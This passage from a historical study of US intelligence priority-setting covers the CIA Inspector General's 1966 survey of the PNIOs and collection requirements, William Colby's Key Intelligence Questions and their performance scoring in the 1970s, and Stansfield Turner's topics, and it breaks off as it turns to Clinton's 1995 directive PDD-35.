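Kenneth Greer, an inspector on the same staff, later wrote its history, *The Office of the Inspector General* (1973). He reports that the average survey took six to eight months and that most inspectors served for two to four years. John Earman, the Inspector General from 1962 to 1968, read each draft, marked the passages he doubted with paper clips and sent the text back until he was satisfied. In 1964 the agency's economic research office objected so strongly to a draft about itself that Earman stopped showing drafts to the offices under inspection, although he later relented somewhat. The people criticised in 1966 may therefore have had little chance to correct the text.

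The inspectors followed requirements across the agency, from the analyst who wanted a fact to the collector who might obtain it. They compared the priority lists issued since 1950 and counted the outstanding requests. They also asked senior officers who had worked on the PNIOs whether the lists were useful, and questioned clandestine officers who had recently returned from foreign stations. When the CIA released the survey in 2006, it withheld 144 pages, including the chapters on signals and overhead imagery, so readers can see the inspectors' conclusions on those subjects but not most of the evidence behind them.

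The inspectors admitted to an "unusually cantankerous tone", and finding fault was their job. They blamed some of the excess on the military's habit of asking for everything, a familiar CIA complaint about a rival, but they aimed most of their criticism at the CIA's own managers.

### Something for everybody

The inspectors admired the first list, from 1950, which left out even the Korean War because the war did not bear directly on the Soviet threat to the United States. They wrote that "the dam broke" in 1954, when the list grew to 38 items. By 1962 it had 51 objectives, named 48 countries and included subjects as minor as "anti-American sentiment in Iceland". It had four levels of priority, which called for maximum, intensive, major and, at the lowest level, "priority" effort.

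In 1963 the United States Intelligence Board cut the 51 objectives to ten, mainly by merging them and making them vaguer. The list for 1965 gave priority to every communist country and to all of Latin America, Africa, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Its preface described the list as only a "first step" and left unspecified "research personnel" to decide what to collect. The inspectors knew of nobody who had taken the further steps the preface called for.

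The inspectors called the PNIOs "a ritual justification of every kind of activity anybody believes to be desirable". Officials cited them to justify continuing or expanding a programme but never to justify shrinking or closing one. In July 1966 the Intelligence Board deleted four objectives in about thirty seconds. The inspectors found no senior CIA officer who claimed the list was valid or useful, even among the many who had repeatedly had to work on it. In 1959 Bundy had "no doubt" that the annexes on atomic energy and missiles had redirected effort. This seems to contradict the inspectors' findings, but they reported that the Board's committees had since given up writing such annexes because they were not worthwhile.

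Earman had himself seen the list used as a justification. In 1963 he led a working group that had to answer a call for more clandestine effort against Cuba. Greer recounts that DCI John McCone lost patience with him and wrote much of the reply himself. The reply stated that the Intelligence Board already considered Cuba a top-priority target and had said so in the PNIOs, and that the CIA would continue to press its operations aggressively. The passage mentions no operation that the objective had prompted.

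Even a ritual justification can affect spending if budget officers accept it. Some middle-ranking officers feared that deleting an objective would cut their budgets, and the inspectors answered only that the record suggested these fears were unfounded. In January 1966 the CIA's planning office issued a paper with some twenty references to priorities, most of them written as if somebody had already settled what the government needed. If such phrases helped a programme survive, the PNIOs did affect spending, by protecting existing work. The released pages contain no budget figures that could rule this out. The inspectors also said the PNIOs perpetuated a "paranoid view of history" in which communists were behind every local upheaval, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody paid the list any attention.

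### China, Soviet research and the crises nobody listed

The inspectors' best evidence came from two subjects that had ranked near the top of the list for years. China had been almost as prominent as the Soviet Union in the PNIOs since 1954, and 25 of the 51 objectives of 1962 concerned it wholly or partly. Yet the inspectors judged that the American effort against China had never matched this emphasis in size or intensity. They cited an October 1965 report by a General Reynolds, who had found that the agencies had collected more on some important Chinese subjects than they had the staff to exploit. Even if the agencies hired every China specialist leaving the universities for several years, they would not have enough for the jobs they had called essential.

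The other subject was Soviet research and development, which had always appeared in the top level. DCI William Raborn asked each armed service to list what it needed to know about Soviet research, and nothing new emerged. But the agencies had only recently begun any special effort to collect on it.

In both cases a high rank lasted for years without a matching effort. This evidence is better than the opinions of officers who liked or disliked the list, because it compares the list's priorities with what the agencies did. The list may still have had a small effect. China might have received even less attention at a lower rank, and the inspectors had no comparable unlisted country to check this against. A shortage of people who read Chinese would also have limited even an agency that fully followed the list.

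A smaller case was closer to a test of whether listing a priority changes collection. In January 1966 a quarterly supplement to the PNIOs included an item on potential resistance to communism in the Far East, because the Intelligence Board wanted an estimate on the subject. Several agencies also sent out worldwide requirements. The inspectors reported that the supplement and the requirements together did not produce "a single item of usable information", and the Board withdrew its request for the estimate.

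They then asked whether the lists had at least identified future trouble.

| Event | What the lists contained |
|---|---|
| Fidel Castro takes power in Cuba, January 1959 | Two of the 48 objectives of September 1958 concerned Latin America, and neither named Cuba. Castro first appeared in May 1960 |
| Overthrow of President Diem in South Vietnam, November 1963 | The August 1963 list had a vague reference to Southeast Asia, and its supplement concentrated on Laos, Malaysia and Indonesia |
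| Revolution in Brazil, 1964 | Five references to Cuba and Castro, and one to the rest of Latin America |
| US Marines land in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | No mention in the lists of 1962 to 1964 or in the supplements of January and March 1965 |
| War between India and Pakistan, 1965 | The June 1965 list warned of Arab–Israeli fighting but not of this war, which the next supplement added after it had ended |

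The Arab–Israeli warning had appeared in every list from 1954 to 1965. The drafters dropped it from the annual list in 1966, a year before the Six-Day War.

These misses reflect the drafters' foresight more than the list's influence, and Montague's colleagues had deliberately tried to keep passing crises off it. The inspectors also wrote that the agencies had often paid attention to potential crises far in advance, even though the list did not reflect it. Policymakers had other ways of making their wishes known, and the agencies responded to those. So some unlisted subjects received more effort than their omission implied, while China received less than its place near the top implied. If the list had steered collection, effort would have matched rank more closely.

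### Nine hundred requests and the flood of 1962

The inspectors counted well over 900 numbered requirements for the CIA's clandestine service below the level of the PNIOs, and analysts had made hundreds more requests without registering them. The Pentagon had 316 requirements outstanding with CIA collectors, and the State Department had 39. One analyst in the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence wrote 52 requirements in 1965, while hundreds of analysts elsewhere wrote none.

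The inspectors concluded that the number of requirements on a subject depended on the habits of analysts and their offices, and bore no relation to the subject's importance or to how much the agencies still had to learn about it. Filling out a form was often easier than searching the files, and some analysts seemed to write requirements so that nobody could later accuse them of failing to ask. Few requirements came with a reason or an indication of which part mattered most. Usually nobody senior to the author had checked that the need was real.

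The inspectors found no intelligence failure that anyone could attribute to a lack of requirements. So many requests were outstanding that almost any missed event would have been covered by one, even if nobody was working on it. The finding therefore doesn't show that agencies had given each subject enough attention. The inspectors concluded that some failures came from asking too many questions too often.

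The inspectors' example was Cuba in 1962, before the missile crisis. As Soviet arms arrived on the island, officials in Washington sent out requirements on the build-up with what the inspectors called "shrill urgency". Collectors responded with a flood of low-level reports, almost all of them unsatisfactory, which drew attention away from the reports that later proved to be good. The inspectors took this account from the post-mortem on the crisis, and Earman's staff would have known the material well, having worked on three reports about it.

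Extra collection can leave an analyst worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he can check 50 reports carefully each week and cannot tell in advance which are good. In an ordinary week he receives 50, of which five are good, and he finds all five. Then urgent requirements bring in 1,000 reports, of which ten are good. There are now twice as many good reports, but if he checks 50 at random he will find, on average, only 10 × (50 ÷ 1,000) = 0.5 of them. He could do better by sorting reports by source, but sorting also takes time. Measured by the number of reports, collection would have improved twentyfold, and the inspectors complained that the agency tended to measure itself this way.

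The Cuban case is also evidence that requirements can change what collectors do, at least when the requirements are urgent and everyone knows that senior officials want answers. The inspectors did not credit the PNIOs with the flood of reports, and they did not separate the effect of the requirements from that of the build-up, which gave people in Cuba much more to report.

The same imbalance affected technical collection. By 1966 the agencies had warehouses full of signals tapes that nobody had exploited and miles of film that interpreters had examined only superficially. Both were known to contain useful information on the two top targets. A 1965 survey by Earman's staff, which Greer describes, had already found that officials were expanding photographic collection, and writing requirements for it, with too little regard for how much film the interpreters could handle. Ranking such a subject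 higher would only have added to the backlog unless it also brought more analysts.

Sometimes officials had a collection system first and then found requirements for it. The CIA inspectors noted that officials looked for other uses for the U-2 after the Soviet Union shot down Powers's plane in May 1960.

The inspectors also argued that the volume of material was making finished intelligence more superficial. They said, for instance, that signs of the upheaval then under way in China had been published months before events drew the agency's attention to it, but its analysts had taken to skimming. They conceded that nobody could prove or disprove the wider argument, and that it probably applied least to Soviet military power, which the agencies had studied intensely.

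### What did move the collectors

The inspectors thought "priority" still meant something when a manager applied it to an activity he controlled. The head of the clandestine service sent each overseas station a Related Mission Directive, which set out what the station was to do. The inspectors considered these directives generally effective because they took account of what the station could achieve, left out trivial subjects and came from someone the station had to obey. Managers also set meaningful priorities when they assigned targets to a single reconnaissance mission. The PNIOs came from a committee that commanded no collectors, and the inspectors found that the committee's directive had no power to direct them.

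The inspectors gave much of the credit for sensible collection to the collectors' own experience, which gave them a sense of what mattered and knowledge of what would work. But habit or a narrow outlook could lead collectors astray, and they were slow to notice new subjects. Only an executive decision could then correct them. The inspectors thought progress on China would depend on the managers who assigned money and posts and who recruited and trained people.

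An order from the DCI did not guarantee useful work, though. When he told the Office of Current Intelligence to monitor the West Indies, it published three special reports. One was a ten-page essay, "Trends in the Lesser Antilles", which went to 1,646 recipients and reported, among other things, that a town in Guadeloupe had a communist mayor. The inspectors thought the office could have followed the subject without publishing the essay. Still, the reports are clearer evidence of influence than anything the inspectors found for the PNIOs, since the office produced them only because the DCI had asked.

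Direct work between analysts and collectors impressed the inspectors most. Collectors could issue a Notice of Intelligence Potential to tell analysts that a particular source or opportunity had become available and to invite questions. The inspectors found this far superior to the other numbered requirements, and Heffter had found the same of the questions that collectors invited in his day. The inspectors wanted much more of it, because the collector already knew he could reach somebody who might answer.

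They were more surprised by the Current Intelligence Reporting List, a successor to the lists that some of Heffter's station chiefs had refused to handle. It came out in seven regional volumes of about a hundred pages each, revised every four months. It had no official status, and because it didn't rank its questions, one about artistic expression in Costa Rica looked as important as one about Soviet weapons. Some hardened operators called it "a letter to Santa Claus". Even so, all the returning clandestine officers knew it and had found it useful. One senior officer said it helped people in the field more than any other guidance document.

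This is testimony from users, and the inspectors could not check it against reports, which seldom cited the list. But collectors had no duty to use the list, so their liking for it is some evidence that it was useful. It gave them current background and questions in the analysts' own words. A list may therefore influence collectors by giving them information they lack, even if they are not required to follow it.

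It may also have passed on some of the PNIOs' influence. According to its foreword, its contents reflected the objectives in the PNIOs' quarterly supplement. If the editors did use those objectives, a few could have reached people in the field who never opened a PNIO. The inspectors quoted the foreword but did not follow it up. They wanted to abolish the supplements because they saw no sign that these had "the slightest effect" on what the agencies did.

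### A list for national survival

The inspectors made 27 recommendations, and those on priorities went back to the 1950 list. They wanted to limit the PNIOs to questions on which national survival depended. Everything else would go into DCID 1/2, the general outline, which they said nobody had taken seriously for twelve years. They admitted that no one would learn anything new from the short list, but they valued it for what it excluded, because officials could no longer cite it in support of everything.

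The CIA survey was harsher about the clandestine target list. It recommended giving the list's small secretariat enough staff to update the list, and suspending the rest of the clandestine requirements system until that was done, except for questions written for known sources.

John Bross, the DCI's deputy for evaluating intelligence programmes, read the survey in February 1967 and thought it "brilliant" apart from its treatment of the PNIOs. In a CIA memorandum, *The Inspector General's Survey on Foreign Intelligence Collection Requirements* (1967), he wrote that any two people would disagree about what belonged on a short list. For example, the inspectors had complained of a preoccupation with communism, while others thought communism was the main threat.

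Bross's deeper objection was that even an agreed list would not settle the choices managers faced. Everyone would include the Soviet missile programme, but that would not help managers decide which of the many systems collecting on missiles to expand and which to close. A signal from one radar might matter greatly but be too narrow and short-lived for a national list. The 1963 committee had wanted a permanent staff to take each broad problem and work out what the agencies could answer from existing data, what needed more analysis and what needed new collection, but nobody had created one. Bross had looked into the idea in 1964 and decided that such a staff would probably produce papers that nobody heeded. He now suggested giving the task to an existing committee on critical collection problems. He thought rewriting the PNIOs would achieve little without such a body.

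Another official, in the CIA's *Comment on 'Foreign Intelligence Collection Requirements'* (1967), called the survey well written but "another exercise in frustration". He thought it addressed the duties of division chiefs but not those of the president, the National Security Council and the DCI, who would have to be the ones to limit demand. He doubted they would take an interest, because the intelligence budget, though large to the CIA, "just doesn't hurt that much".

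The agency's managers then changed the recommendations. The Directorate of Intelligence, where most analysts worked, had to respond to 20 of the 27. The inspectors had wanted each division chief to certify that every requirement filled a real gap and that his analysts could handle the answers. According to the CIA's *Inspector General's Report on Foreign Intelligence Collection Requirements* (1967), the directorate's reviewers replaced this with a plan for an advisory group that would help chiefs find practical measures. The CIA's *Memorandum for Deputy Director of Central Intelligence* (1967) records that in May officials proposed disbanding the Collection Guidance Staff, which published the reporting list and was the office the inspectors had most wanted to strengthen. A new requirements staff was to take over much of its work.

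By January 1968 Vice Admiral Rufus Taylor, the deputy DCI, could report "a good deal of progress", including a 90-day trial of procedures for checking requirements on human sources. But his memorandum, the CIA's *Cunningham Report* (1968), evidently named after this survey, mentioned a "very strong feeling" inside the agency that information would keep arriving at the same rate even if the CIA suspended every requirement. The machinery of collection had become so extensive that it "isn't easily turned off". Taylor noted imagery as a possible exception, which fits Heffter's argument that directives work better for machines with visible limits than for spies. The agency never tested this feeling by suspending its requirements.

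The proposal for a shorter list reached the deputy DCI at the same time. The committee that drafted it accepted the inspectors' verdict. In its report, in the CIA's *PNIOs* (1968), the committee justified reform by arguing that "it is easier to rewrite them than to abolish them". Abolition would have taken more political effort at the Intelligence Board than the subject deserved. The draft contained five objectives, to be revised only when a Board member asked. A supplement of "Other Questions of Unusual Current Interest" would hold temporary subjects. Panama was the only Latin American country in it, because the canal treaties were expected to matter in 1968.

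National survival was harder to define than the inspectors had implied. A committee of the Intelligence Board had recently listed more than two hundred intelligence objectives and called only six critical to survival. Soviet ground forces were not among the six. The drafters covered all Soviet and Chinese military forces anyway, because readers had told them that an earlier, narrower version would provoke maximum opposition.

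Thomas Karamessines, who headed the clandestine service, approved of the general approach but objected to this wording. The earlier version had mentioned the "strategic military forces" of the Soviet Union, but the drafters had removed "strategic". He warned that the armed services would now press his officers for any military information on the two countries and cite the PNIOs in support. He suggested limiting the objective to "major changes" or "major aspects". He also noted that the existing 1966 list was less sweeping than its replacement, which was supposed to be stricter.

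Karamessines's objection is the best evidence against the claim that the list made no practical difference. He managed the collectors, and he expected the omission of one adjective to bring more demands on them. The armed services had fought over similar wording in 1954. But he was predicting pressure, which his service might have resisted, and he gave no example of an operation that the existing wording had changed. A list can be useful in arguments between offices without deciding the outcome. In January 1968 the draft was still a CIA proposal that the Intelligence Board had not yet considered.

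### The view from the budget office

Officials outside the CIA soon reached similar conclusions about the wider system. In July 1969, *Report on Defense Intelligence*, by assistant secretary of defense Froehlke (1969), traced many of the Pentagon's intelligence problems to how it allocated resources against requirements. In 1971 James Schlesinger, a White House budget official, reviewed the whole intelligence community for President Nixon. According to the *Schlesinger Report*, a later account of his review, he found that users of intelligence treated it as "a free good, so that demand exceeds supply, priorities are not established", and that quality suffered.

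The economic argument helps explain the inspectors' 900 requirements. An analyst or a general who asked for information paid nothing for it, so he had no reason to ask for less. By then the government had been issuing priority objectives for more than twenty years, but they had not made anyone who wanted more on one subject accept less on another. Schlesinger also found that expensive technology had made collectors more influential than analysts within their agencies, so collection guided production. The intelligence cycle and the PNIOs were based on the assumption that production guided collection.

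Schlesinger, as a budget official, had an interest in finding waste, and the inspectors had a duty to find fault. Neither review compared subjects that had moved up the priority list with similar subjects that had not. But Schlesinger criticized the military agencies as well as the CIA, so the inspectors were not alone in finding excess demand, and the problem was not confined to their own employer. Nixon responded to Schlesinger's review in November 1971, and from then on presidents expected the DCI to oversee the preparation of the community's budgets as well as set its priorities.

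## Performance scoring: the Key Intelligence Questions of the 1970s

Nixon's directive of November 1971 also created the National Security Council Intelligence Committee, made up of officials who used intelligence. It was to tell the agencies what policymakers needed and to judge the intelligence they received. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, chaired it. The other members were the DCI, Richard Helms, the attorney general, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and senior officials from the State and Defense Departments. At the first meeting, in December, Helms said the agencies had never had a formal way to learn what their main customers thought of their work. He also wanted to know what those customers could do without.

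They seldom told him. James Marchio recounts in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) that a year later the committee had not met again. By November 1973 it had sent its chairman six papers that required a response, and he had formally answered none. Intelligence officers made up half of the committee's working group, and Andrew Marshall of Kissinger's staff complained that they seemed unable to criticise themselves. In October 1974 William Colby, who had become DCI a year earlier, replaced them with policy staff.

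The new members were more willing to complain. Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, said customers often did not know whom to ask for intelligence and were uneasy about conclusions whose limits were not stated. But a plan to survey the readers of four daily publications never got started, and President Ford abolished the committee in February 1976. After talking with a National Security Council officer, one senior intelligence official had become convinced that Kissinger expected the intelligence agencies to improve on their own because he had no time to direct them.

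Hulnick complained that policy officials rarely give collectors guidance. In this case, they rarely gave it even after a president ordered them to. Colby therefore had intelligence officers write Key Intelligence Questions (KIQs) based on what they thought policymakers wanted, and then had the same officers grade the agencies on their answers.

### Who wrote the questions

In his memoir, Colby called the existing requirements system an "enormous paper exercise". He wanted to replace it with a simple set of questions about the main problems of the day. In *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974* he described the questions as the "primary near term guide" to collection, analysis and production. He also wrote that the questions, and how well each agency answered them, would influence later decisions about resources. No earlier American priority list had linked agencies' resources to their performance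 in this way.

The National Intelligence Officers drafted the Key Intelligence Questions with colleagues in the agencies, trying to anticipate what policymakers would want. Colby had appointed these senior officials in October 1973, each to cover a region or a subject. They replaced the Board of National Estimates, which had drafted the PNIOs. George Carver, who led the officers, said that in a perfect world the National Security Council staff would have written the questions. The officers had no authority over collectors, and Marshall had warned Kissinger that they would have to rely on personal influence and might settle for producing estimates instead of planning collection and analysis together.

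The officers circulated a first set of questions on 30 October 1973. Members of the Intelligence Board and of Kissinger's committee then proposed so many additions that Colby's deputy for community affairs, Daniel Graham, regrouped the list around policy issues and still left out many of the proposals. In January 1974 the list contained 72 questions on 31 topics, more than the PNIOs had ever contained. Graham told Colby that this was more than anyone could evaluate that year.

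Policymakers did comment when Colby wrote to them individually. Kissinger called the questions a "promising beginning" and Paul Volcker, at the Treasury, a "good first effort". But William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, thought they were too imprecise to guide either spending or scoring, and Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted fewer of them. Moorer also warned that an agency judged only on its service to the National Security Council might neglect the many people below that level who relied on defence intelligence. Colby replied that the questions did not cover all requirements and that he did not mean them to harm departmental work.

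Almost all the questions are still secret, but the CIA has released four from the list for fiscal 1975, which ran from July 1974 to June 1975. All four concern Soviet strategic forces:

- what the Soviet Union wanted from its strategic weapons, and whether it meant to catch up with the United States or to gain some sort of superiority;
- how accurate four new intercontinental missiles were, the SS-X-16, 17, 18 and 19;
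- what doctrine and plans it had for deploying, controlling and using nuclear forces;
- how close it was to being able to detect and locate submarines in the open ocean.

The officers graded both kinds of question on the same scale. The question about accuracy has a numerical answer that enough missile tests might reveal, but the question about Soviet aims could stay open for decades however hard anyone worked on it.

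### From question to commitment

Montague had complained of a gap between the national objectives and the requirements that collectors received, and Colby's programme included a step intended to fill it. For fiscal 1975, each question was to have a strategy statement that set objectives for collection and production, and specific agencies committed to parts of the work. For the question about submarines, for example, one agency might promise to record signals during Soviet naval exercises, another to interview emigrant engineers, and a third to write a paper by the spring. At the end of the year, an official could check whether each agency had done what it promised.

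Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, first tried the scoring on 12 questions. His instructions, *Key Intelligence Questions Evaluation Process (KEP)* (1974), required two reports on each question. In the baseline report, the National Intelligence Officer recorded what the agencies knew, what they wanted to know and how they expected to find out. He could list at most five gaps in their information. About six months later, he wrote a performance report on what they had learned, what they still did not know, how much effort they had put in and whether the users were satisfied. Questions the agencies had answered would leave the list, and those they had partly answered could return in a new form.

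The timetable was optimistic. The instructions went out on 20 February 1974, and the baseline reports were due on 1 March. The performance reports were due on 1 October, and Colby hoped to use their conclusions in the budget recommendations he would send the president in November.

The form for the first full year, *Key Intelligence Questions Evaluation Program*, had three parts. In the first, the officer graded performance on his question on a seven-step scale from "completely satisfied" through "partially satisfied" to "totally unsatisfied". He also gave a figure for the share of new information each collection method had contributed, and judged whether each agency had kept its commitments. In the other two parts, the managers of the intelligence programmes estimated what they had spent on the question and listed the problems that had held them back. The officer had to discuss policymakers'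 reactions only where they differed from his own judgment.

An invented example shows how a budget officer could have used such a form, and where he could have gone wrong. Suppose the officer for Soviet weapons attributes 60 per cent of the year's gain in knowledge about submarines to intercepted signals, 30 per cent to satellite photographs and 10 per cent to human sources. Managers estimate the costs at $20 million for signals, $50 million for photographs and $1 million for human sources. Dividing each cost by its share gives $0.33 million per percentage point for signals, $1.67 million for photographs and $0.1 million for human sources.

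Human sources seem to give the best value, but if a single defector supplied all ten points, spending another million dollars on human sources might produce nothing more. The satellites may have photographed both wheat fields and missile silos on the same orbits, so the $50 million figure depends on how a manager divided their cost among several questions. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, even in a year when the agencies learned almost nothing.

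At a meeting in January 1974, several of Carver's officers said that they could not rate collection systems because only analysts who handled the raw information could do so. The form for the following year still required the ratings from them.

Albert Hall, the assistant secretary of defense for intelligence, objected that the officers would be marking their own work. Carver replied that they were monitoring the agencies on the DCI's behalf, and that cabinet-level customers were too busy to fill in forms but talked to the officers all the time. Hall's argument was stronger, because the same officer helped write the question, oversaw the estimates on the subject, awarded the grade and reported whether the customer was happy. Carver's choice is understandable given the customers' silence since 1971, but the grades were still not independent.

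### The pilot and the first full year

The staff who ran the pilot thought it had worked. Their November 1974 report gave the baseline reviews' findings on 11 of the questions. Officers had identified 49 gaps in information, two-fifths of them political, and 21 weaknesses in analysis. The agencies had made 317 commitments to collect information to fill these gaps, an average of six or seven per gap, and 170 commitments to produce reports. Communications intercepts made up the largest share of the collection commitments, about a fifth.

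This showed who was doing what about a national priority better than anything the Cold War lists had yielded. But the staff added that the pilot "did not appear to stimulate any new production commitments". The 170 were apparently reports that the agencies already planned to write and had now filed under a key question. This is the clearest sign of relabelling in the programme's history, and it comes from people who wanted the programme to succeed. Nobody seems to have checked the 317 promises to collect in the same way, and they may have included new work.

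Colby's staff launched the full programme for fiscal 1975 in June 1974, before the pilot was over. By October they were reporting confusion over what the programme required, who should do the work and how. Each National Intelligence Officer wrote strategies in his own way. Some asked individual offices directly for promises, bypassing the committees that normally assigned collection. Some production managers were reluctant to respond to requests that arrived one at a time. In March 1975, three-quarters of the way through the fiscal year, Carver's officers and Colby's budget staff were still arguing about how much detail the scores needed.

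The results were due in August 1975, and Colby received a draft the following January, a few weeks before he left office. According to the draft, the agencies had satisfactorily answered about two-thirds of the questions. On 42 of them they had essentially met the goals in their strategies, at a cost of about a third of the intelligence community's operating budget. That averages about 0.8 per cent of the budget per question. If those 42 are the two-thirds, the list had about 63 questions. The drafters believed the exercise had shown how the agencies used their resources and had taken a reasonable amount of management time.

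These figures are the best evidence that the programme did some good, but they are poor evidence that the list changed anything. Meeting the goals on 42 national questions is an achievement if the goals were demanding, and before 1974 no DCI could have said even roughly what his priorities cost. But the draft had no comparable figure for the year before, and Soviet missiles would have taken a large part of the budget even without a written question about them. Nor did anyone score unlisted subjects, on which the agencies may also have met two-thirds of their goals. The grades depended on the officers' subjective judgment, and the drafters found it "almost impossible" to measure performance in production because the strategies differed so much in precision and detail.

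Colby's staff then argued over whether to circulate the results. Five proposals to revise the programme followed in May 1976, but the new DCI, George H. W. Bush, adopted none of them. In July the National Intelligence Officers agreed that the questions and their scoring had failed as a way to set priorities and to allocate and account for resources. They wanted the scoring "interred with a stake through its heart". The officers had done most of the paperwork and were glad to be rid of it, which is a reason to discount their tone. But they had also awarded the grades, so they were among the people best placed to judge how useful the grades were.

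### Readers with a checklist

Colby also judged the agencies by having people read their reports. Marchio's article *Review of National Intelligence* (2018) describes the Product Review Division, a team of 13 that Colby set up early in 1974. In October the division began a two-month trial in which each reviewer read the finished reports on his area every day. For each report, he filled in a sheet with the key questions it addressed, its notable points and an overall judgment.

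The reviewer for Latin America, Greece, Turkey and Cyprus found that day-to-day reporting "has not focused on the KIQs". He wrote that analysts were producing too much for the sake of producing and often failed to explain what their facts meant. A summary of the November reports, apparently those on East Asia, classed more than half of 99 items as "marginal" or "filler". The reviewers also found titles that the text did not support, dubious sourcing and contradictions of earlier reports. Reporting on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe received better reviews.

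Heffter, Montague and Bundy could offer only impressions of whether agencies followed the priority list, but these reviewers compared the list with what the agencies produced. In at least one region, the reviewer found that analysts were mostly writing about other subjects. The trial was short, and the agencies had received the year's final questions only at the end of July. Daily reporting also follows the news, so a long estimate would have been a fairer place to look for an answer to a standing question. Even so, the reviewer's finding makes the draft scores of January 1976 look less impressive.

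In December 1974 the division began publishing its findings in a journal, the *Review of National Intelligence*. The journal had a trial issue and three regular issues, in February 1975, June 1975 and August 1976, and then closed. The division's deputy chief had foreseen difficulty, writing that his colleagues were "about as welcome in some quarters as tax collectors". A Defense Intelligence Agency official asked, "Who are all these anonymous people?" The division answered in the June issue with a note on its staff, all but one of whom had at least eight years' experience in intelligence.

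The head of intelligence at the State Department said he found the journal useful, and CIA staff thought the second issue more balanced than the first. Bush's deputy called the last issue a first-class piece of work. The most persistent criticism was that the journal contained too little from the policymakers who used the reports. Hall had the same complaint about the scores.

Congressional investigations took up the division's time in 1975, and by mid-1976 its chief, his superior and Colby had all gone. The journal's final issue had already dropped the statistical summaries that were prominent in the first two. While planning the journal, one reviewer had wanted such statistics to record how finished reports related to the key questions and what each collection method contributed to them. The division's successor tried one general review, based mostly on interviews, which left out the link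 to the key questions. The successor did not repeat it.

### How to earn a good mark

Colby's form recorded the "degree of achievement" of the objectives in the strategy statement, and the agencies helped to set those objectives. An agency therefore had easier ways to get a high score than learning more, such as promising less. Suppose two agencies each face ten gaps in what they know about a foreign army. The first commits to filling the three easiest and fills all three. The second commits to filling all ten and fills six. The first has met 100 per cent of its objectives and the second 60 per cent, although the second has learned twice as much.

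Vague wording helps in the same way, because almost any report on a country counts as part of an answer if the question is broad enough. The pilot's staff noticed that officers had described some gaps too generally. But they also heard demands both for broad questions that would cover the full range of an agency's work and for narrow ones that would let spending be traced. They settled on broad questions, with narrower ones underneath where appropriate. Hall, among others, continued to ask for a short list of specific factual questions whose answers would soon affect a decision. That would have made scoring easier, but it would have excluded the question of what the Soviet Union wanted from its strategic weapons, which probably mattered more to a president than the accuracy of any one missile.

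A third method is to describe work already under way as a response to the question, as the agencies seem to have done with the 170 reports.

The agencies had a motive to use all three. When staff briefed the Defense Intelligence Agency's collection managers in March 1974, the meeting ran far over time because the managers feared that the scores would be used to single out weak systems for cuts. Colby later recalled that the bureaucracy had used its "infinite ability to obfuscate" because low marks might become grounds for budget cuts. He had wanted the scores to have consequences, but agencies had more reason to manage their marks when more money depended on them, and the officers had few means of checking what managers told them about cost and effort.

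Scoring also doesn't separate effort from luck. An agency that doubled its work on Soviet submarine detection might still end the year "largely unsatisfied" because the Soviet navy kept its secrets well, while another might get a high grade because a defector walked into an embassy. If the baseline was set honestly, a score can show that the agencies know more than they did and which of them failed to do what they had promised. It can't show that the list was the reason without a comparison with unlisted subjects, which would have meant more work for officers who could barely finish the forms they had.

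### Marks without money

The scores could affect collection only if someone could move money in response. An unnamed member of Colby's staff argued in June 1974 that the programme would fail for lack of anyone who could. The people who set requirements and the people who divided resources worked separately, he wrote, and "never the twain meet". On the collection side, nobody could review the whole task and decide which systems should do less. He thought the scoring would address only a small part of the problem unless the government changed the structure.

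The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, reached a similar view of the system as a whole. Its report, *Foreign and Military Intelligence of the United States* (1976), describes the textbook intelligence cycle as "barely recognizable" in practice. Customers rarely took the time to define what they needed, and when they did, there was no effective way to turn their needs into requirements. Managers therefore wrote requirements from what they thought customers needed and what they thought their own organisations could produce. Resources tended to follow each agency's concerns, and most collectors served their parent departments first.

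This passage does not separate the key questions from the rest of the system, and the committee was mainly concerned with abuses of power. Yet it was writing after two years of Colby's programme, which he had designed to create the link that the committee could not find. The Church Committee also concluded that the budget role Nixon had given the DCI in 1971 had "faltered". A DCI could complain about a low mark for another department's satellites or attachés, but had little power to cut their funds.

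Later historians have mostly ignored the programme. Richard Betts treated it as an example of "the frustration of many innovative attempts to set requirements". Marchio is kinder, calling it unfinished business and arguing that no DNI since 2005 has attempted anything as ambitious. He also credits Colby's officers with the idea for the National Intelligence Managers, posts the government created decades later to bring together collection and analysis on a subject. Marchio spent 11 years evaluating reports for the DNI's office, so he may be inclined to favour evaluation, but his account includes most of the evidence against the programme.

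The officers were more successful than the scoring. They outlasted Colby, and a 1977 CIA study based on interviews found that policymakers credited them with helping to connect policy offices with the producers of intelligence. In a memorandum of August 1974, one policymaker had praised the officer for Southeast Asia for quickly getting an answer from several agencies. The CIA's inspectors had similarly been more impressed in 1966 by direct contact between analysts and collectors than by any list. This is evidence that a well-placed person can get a question answered regardless of its rank or score.

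### Turner's topics

Stansfield Turner, who became DCI in 1977 under President Carter, replaced the key questions with National Intelligence Topics, another list of priority subjects. A new list could do little to fix the faults of Colby's programme unless Turner also got policymakers to say whether they were satisfied and tied their answers to the budget.

The agencies had achieved neither by the end of the following year. In December 1978 a study for the intelligence community, which Marchio describes, examined two problems: users were giving no meaningful feedback on their satisfaction, and officials had no data that could justify an intelligence programme when they made budget decisions. Colby had set out to solve both problems five years earlier. Collectors may still have followed Turner's topics more closely than Colby's questions, but Turner's staff could not have demonstrated it without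 such data. The study recommended that the CIA and the military agencies hold a conference to design an evaluation system for the whole community. Sixteen months later, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence held a seminar on how to evaluate the intelligence product.

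## Inquiries after surprises: US priorities from 1995 to 2005

Researchers can test the priority tiers that President Clinton set in March 1995 somewhat better than Turner's topics, because three surprises in the following decade led to official inquiries. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and American agencies gave no warning. Al-Qaeda attacked the United States in September 2001. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the weapons that American agencies had said Iraq possessed turned out not to exist.

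Inquiries can get documents and testimony that historians usually wait decades for. For the Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002) on the September 11 attacks, the House and Senate intelligence committees held nine public hearings and thirteen closed sessions, and the inquiry's staff reviewed almost 500,000 pages from the agencies. But investigators start from a known failure and look for its causes, which affects what they find.

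### What the tiers required

Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 35 (PDD-35) on 2 March 1995. The text is secret, but NSA's *Intelligence Priorities* (1995), an internal newsletter declassified in 2010, summarises the directive's upper tiers.

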